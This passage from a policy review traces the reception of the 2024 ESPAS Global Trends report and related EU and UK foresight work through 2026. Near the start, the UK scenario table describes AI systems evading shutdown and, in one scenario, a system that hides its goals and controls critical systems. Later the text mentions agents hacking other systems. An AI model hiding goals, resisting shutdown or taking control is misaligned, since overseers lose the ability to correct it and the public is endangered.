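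*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, took a broader approach. Its five scenarios vary six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation. Officials scored each from 1 to 5. A high score for security means AI systems stay under control and misuse is limited.

| Scenario | Capability | Security | How well humans keep control |
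|---|---|---|---|
| *Slow Burn* | 1 | 4 | Agents sometimes surprise operators, for example by deleting emails |
| *Open Frontier* | 1 | 2 | Operators occasionally lose control of systems, which then evade shutdown |
| *Augmented Growth* | 3 | 5 | Systems generally act as intended |
| *Transformation Economy* | 3 | 4 | Systems generally act as intended |
| *Take-Off* | 5 | 1 | The leading system hides its goals and controls critical systems |

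More capable AI does not always score as less safe in these scenarios. *Open Frontier* has some of the least capable systems but more serious failures than the two mid-capability scenarios. In *Take-Off*, the leading system acquires its goals by accident during training, and its developers ignore warnings because they are in an arms race. The Government Office for Science says that, in the most extreme case, this could threaten human existence.

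Both sets of scenarios describe a mechanism, which the ESPAS sentence does not, and they largely agree that it involves hidden goals, weak oversight and pressure to move fast. Their agreement is not fully independent, because Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and Hamish Hobbs appear in the acknowledgements of both. Detail can also make a story seem more likely than it is, even though the ending depends on every step happening.

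Neither document estimates how likely its scenarios are, and the Government Office for Science explicitly rules this out of scope, so it would be unfair to fault the ESPAS report for not giving a probability. The Government Office for Science did explain how departments could use its scenarios. The health department, for instance, adapted three of them, including *Take-Off*, to find weak points in its plans.

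AI has also changed a great deal since the ESPAS report came out in April 2024. The Government Office for Science cites tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of the longest software tasks a leading model can complete in about half of attempts. The length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. A system that works alone for hours has more opportunity to do harm before anyone notices, though the tests do not show that AI systems want to resist control.

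### Was one sentence enough?

The drafters had good reasons to write so little. They had to cover ten topics in a text that officials from nine institutions could accept. An AI takeover was a contested idea in 2024, so a longer passage might have been harder to agree on. Even a brief mention put the risk in front of leaders who might not have encountered it elsewhere.

The report's sentence on tipping points in species loss, a disputed idea, shows that a short treatment can be useful, because it cites two opposing sources. A box in the technology chapter has more than 100 words on virtual worlds made by AI, while the sentence on AI catastrophe has 13. The subject was already established enough for officials to work on. The UK Government Office for Science developed its first AI scenarios in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts, although it did not publish them until 2025.

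The report could reasonably leave out a full scenario for lack of space, but it had room for a source and a short explanation. Two more sentences could have explained that AI systems might acquire goals their developers did not intend, and that experts disagree about how likely this is. The technology page could then have included questions for leaders about how the EU would notice such a problem and who would have the authority to act.

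## How policymakers and analysts responded, 2024 to 2026

ESPAS launched the report in the European Parliament on 15 April 2024, less than eight weeks before the European elections. One of the speakers was Maroš Šefčovič, the Commission's Executive Vice-President, whose duties had included strategic foresight since 2019. In *EVP Šefčovič speech on the ESPAS Global Trends Report*, he said the report was most valuable for highlighting areas where decisions could not wait. He named four "burning issues": the EU's geopolitical strategies, the green transition, changes to its economic model and a new social contract.

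These match four of the five domains in the report's final chapter. Šefčovič left out the fifth, technology, apart from one reference to "new geopolitical and technological realities". He did not mention AI, although "Global Trends to 2040" had suggested that generative AI could be the biggest disruptor in the EU's history. He spent far more time on defence. Iran had attacked Israel that weekend, and he admitted that the EU had struggled to supply Ukraine with the ammunition it had promised. The speech was short and the news explains much of its emphasis, but he would probably have mentioned AI if he had read the report as a warning about it.

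Šefčovič also said that he had just shared the report with his fellow Commissioners. Their term was nearly over, and the report was written for the next set of leaders. But several Commissioners, including President Ursula von der Leyen, stayed on after the elections, so the report went to some of its intended readers. There is no public sign of what they thought of it. Responsibility for foresight later passed to the Commissioner for Intergenerational Fairness, Youth, Culture and Sport, according to the European Commission's *Strategic foresight*.

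In *Opening remarks by Vice-President Marc Angel MEP*, given at the November 2023 conference, the Parliament's Vice-President responsible for its part in ESPAS hoped that the conference and the coming report would help to shape the debate before the elections. This does not seem to have happened. There is no sign of press coverage of the report, or of a parliamentary debate on it after the launch event. The drafters had a more modest aim. On the report's official page, the Joint Research Centre's *Choosing Europe's future* (2024), they hope to give the new leadership "useful food for thought".

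### A drafter's summary

A month after the launch, the Parliament's research service published *Choosing Europe's future* (Noonan, 2024), a short summary of the report. Eamonn Noonan was a member of the final drafting team, so the summary shows what one of the report's writers considered most important. Noonan picked out two themes, fragmentation and the connections between trends.

Fragmentation covers divisions within societies, between states, in the world economy and in the spread of technology. Noonan even applies the word to the environment, where the gap is growing between places that are comfortable to live in and places that barely support life. More conflict between states harms the economy, which leaves less money for the climate transition and green technology. Conversely, a breakthrough in energy or materials could speed up the green transition, which could in turn restore prosperity,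 ease tensions between states and make it easier for them to work together on the next technology.

Unlike Šefčovič, Noonan includes technology among the five domains of choice, and repeats the question of how to encourage innovation while guarding against harm. But the summary does not mention AI. Its examples of striking findings are that Europe is warming faster than any other continent, that the EU's working-age population will shrink, and that closing the gap in women's health could add up to USD 1 trillion to the world economy. Lack of space does not fully explain why the "biggest disruptor" is missing, since there was room for the women's health gap. It seems more likely that the drafters did not consider AI one of their main messages.

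### What outside readers saw

The few outside responses came mostly from organisations with a professional interest in foresight. An Italian bulletin, Toniolo Ricerche's *TRENDS Globali 2040* (2024), summarised the report in early May. Spatial Foresight, a company that studies the future of European regions, discussed it in two blog posts that month. The first, *Looking for a positive future perspective (part 1)* (2024), covers geopolitics, the economy, technology and the environment, and calls the report "dire reading". The company objected that people and places across Europe need desirable futures to work towards. It also wondered how far the trends would affect cohesion, the EU's aim of keeping its regions from drifting apart, since they "mean different things to different places". The second, *Looking for a positive future perspective (part 2)* (2024), covers demography, health and wellbeing,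 and ends with the implications for regions.

Noonan, by contrast, thought that the report ended on a hopeful note. Both descriptions are fair, since the ten trend chapters are mostly bad news and the hope is mostly in the conclusion. The point about desirable futures is a good one, because foresight can include describing a future that people want and working out how to get there, which a list of trends with open questions does not do. The point about regions is only partly right. The drafters counted the regions that face a lasting loss of skilled people, but they did not examine the other trends at the regional level.

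The Centre for Future Generations, whose criticisms of the AI passages appear above, was the only one of these readers to focus mainly on AI. Its overview of the report's "key insights" consists almost entirely of passages on technology and preparedness, which the Centre says agree with its own report on five emerging technologies. The overview has very little in common with Noonan's summary. The ESPAS report covers ten trends without ranking them, so readers could easily concentrate on their own subject.

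### Did earlier reports foreshadow EU policy?

The Centre also said the 2024 report was worth taking seriously because earlier editions had been "pivotal in anticipating key shifts in EU policy". It pointed out that the 2019 report highlighted climate change before von der Leyen's first Commission made the European Green Deal its main project. The 2014 report called for a stronger EU in the world, which the Centre linked to the foreign policy of Jean-Claude Juncker's Commission.

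The second example does not fit the dates. Juncker set out his priorities, including a stronger role for the EU in the world, in July 2014, and his Commission took office that November. The second ESPAS report, which ESPAS lists under 2015, came out after that, so it could not have anticipated his priorities. Early drafts may have circulated among officials, and the first ESPAS report had been available since 2012, but the Centre cites neither.

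The timing does allow for influence on the Green Deal, which the Commission presented in December 2019, eight months after the third report. But the Commission had already proposed in November 2018 that the EU become climate-neutral by 2050, so officials writing about long-term trends the following spring could hardly have missed the subject. Reports that cover nearly every area of policy will also match some of the next Commission's priorities, whatever they are. Showing influence would require more specific evidence, such as a policymaker who remembers using the report or a proposal that relies on it. The Centre provides neither, though it says only that the reports anticipated the policies and does not claim that they caused them.

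Angel made a different claim, that ESPAS had acted as a "nudge" to its members and to national governments to use foresight in their daily work. He cited two "Ministers for the Future" on the platform with him as proof that foresight was spreading. National governments appoint these ministers to a network that the Commission announced in its 2020 foresight report. ESPAS may have helped to build support for the network, since the Commission is a leading member, but the ministers are weak evidence of ESPAS's own influence.

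### Three footnotes in 2025

Citations are a more reliable guide to use, and the most likely place to find them is the Commission's own series of foresight reports. It has published one every year since 2020 except in 2024, the election year. The European Commission's *2025 Strategic Foresight Report* (2025), issued that September, was the first under the new leadership. It cites the ESPAS report in three of its 57 footnotes, all in a passage on people's wellbeing:

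- The EU will have 17 million fewer people of working age by 2040 than in 2023.
- Africa's population will grow from 1.2 billion in 2017 to 1.8 billion in 2035, when about half of Africans will be under 21.
- Disparities between regions in the EU are growing and becoming more complex.

The Commission used the ESPAS report as a source of facts, two of them about population, but did not cite any of its strategic choices. Two of the four main challenges that the Commission identifies for the EU closely resemble those choices: how to combine competitiveness with strategic autonomy, and how to balance new technology with safeguards. On autonomy, however, the Commission refers to its own 2021 study, so the question predates the ESPAS report. On preparedness, another prominent theme in the ESPAS report, it credits a report by the former Finnish president Sauli Niinistö, which it says the EU turned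 into policy through its 2025 preparedness strategy.

The Commission does not cite ESPAS on AI either. Its sources include an essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and a paper by the Centre for Future Generations on sudden job losses. The Commission goes well beyond the 2024 text. It describes AI as a general-purpose technology that could give ordinary users abilities once limited to governments and experts, including advanced bioweapons. It calls for "urgent reflection on various scenarios, including the extremes". It also wants the EU to take a precautionary approach to superintelligence and to assess the risk of "misalignment" in the most advanced models, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

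The Commission had an easier task than ESPAS because it was writing seventeen months later, after AI had advanced a great deal. It had also heard from think tanks and through a public call for evidence. Some of the new content, including a box on the political use of brain data, matches what the Centre for Future Generations had found missing in 2024. The citation shows that the Commission used the Centre's work on jobs, but the Centre's influence on the rest is no better proven than ESPAS's influence on the Green Deal.

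The box on brain data, like the other three "on the horizon" boxes in the Commission's report, draws on horizon scanning led by ESPAS. The others cover cartels for raw materials and clean technology, international rules for research on reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, and life in the deep sea and underground. The Commission also consulted its ESPAS partners while writing the report. ESPAS's regular work therefore influenced the 2025 report more than its five-yearly publication did.

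It is unclear how much the ESPAS report affected policy. In *Strategic Foresight Report 2025*, a paper from the Parliament's research service, Damen (2025) observed that the eight areas for action in the Commission's report echo the political guidelines of von der Leyen's second Commission and read more like a political agenda than a foresight analysis. If the priorities came first, the report's three footnotes to ESPAS supported decisions that the Commission had already made. Damen also noted that the Parliament and the Council do not usually take positions on such reports. The Brussels news service Agence Europe did cover the presentation of the Commission's report, in *European Commission aims to be proactive and anticipate crises* (2025).

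### A call for something like ESPAS

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which represents employers, workers and other groups, responded formally to the Commission. It adopted its opinion on 18 March 2026 by 184 votes to none, with three abstentions. *Opinion of the European Economic and Social Committee* (2026) criticises the Commission's report for staying too close to existing policy and relying too much on trends continuing in a straight line. The EESC asked for three contrasting scenarios, one optimistic, one pessimistic and one highly disruptive, and for a record of how each proposed policy would fare in them. It also asked whether the EU's own administration could cope with introducing AI into regulatory and executive work.

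Much of this criticism also applies to the ESPAS report, which has no scenarios. But the EESC never mentions the report or ESPAS, even though it is one of the network's nine members. It recommends a joint foresight exercise for all EU institutions, which sounds very much like ESPAS, except that this exercise would "commit the institutions to a common long-term vision". The ESPAS report does not commit them to anything. The EESC may have had this difference in mind, but one would expect it to explain why the existing network was not enough.

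One ESPAS finding may have reached the EESC's opinion through the Commission's report. The EESC asks for a special study of labour migration because the working-age population is projected to fall by 2040, a projection the Commission took from ESPAS.

The Commission had promised to use alternative scenarios from 2026 onwards. Its call for evidence for the 2026 Strategic Foresight Report ran from 11 December 2025 to 22 January 2026. The subject was how the EU can shape its long-term role in the world, according to *Strategisk fremsynsrapport 2026 for EUs politikkutvikling*, an entry on Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law. Two of the outside readers from 2024 sent contributions, and both returned to their earlier themes. Spatial Foresight (2026) drew on its scenarios for border regions, the Danube area and East Belgium. In its *Call for evidence for the EU's Strategic Foresight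 Report 2026*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) argued that the rapid growth of AI so far was "only an initial step". It expected advanced AI, biotechnology, neurotechnology and climate intervention to bring sharper trade-offs over the next decade. By early December 2026 there was no sign that the Commission had published the report.

### November 2026

ESPAS has continued its horizon scanning, publishing three issues between November 2025 and September 2026. It highlights nine topics from them, including "biobots", personal data as currency and the weaponisation of visual data. AI does not appear in any of the nine titles, though it could well come up under several of them.

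On 3 November 2026 the Parliament and the Commission hosted the annual ESPAS conference, on the future of European security up to 2040. Its seven themes were technology, geopolitics, defence, energy, climate, the economy and society. In its account of the event, ESPAS quotes a sentence from the 2024 report about trends that could cause "interlocking crises at home and abroad" if leaders neglect them. The network evidently still found its report useful after two and a half years, at least as a general argument for thinking ahead.

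The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), adopted the next day, lists on its first page the shocks that the EU has recently witnessed. Alongside Russian attacks on EU soil, surging energy prices, drought and wildfires, it includes "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems". This is much less serious than AI "taking over", but it is the same kind of danger, and it now appears in a document that sets out what the Commission will do. The opening pages also promise a plan for industrial AI in five areas, including health, transport and defence, and measures to strengthen Europe's position in chips, data and computing power. They do not mention ESPAS. The Commission presents the hacking as something that has already happened, which suggests that AI agents are on the first page because of incidents and that foresight had little to do with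 it.
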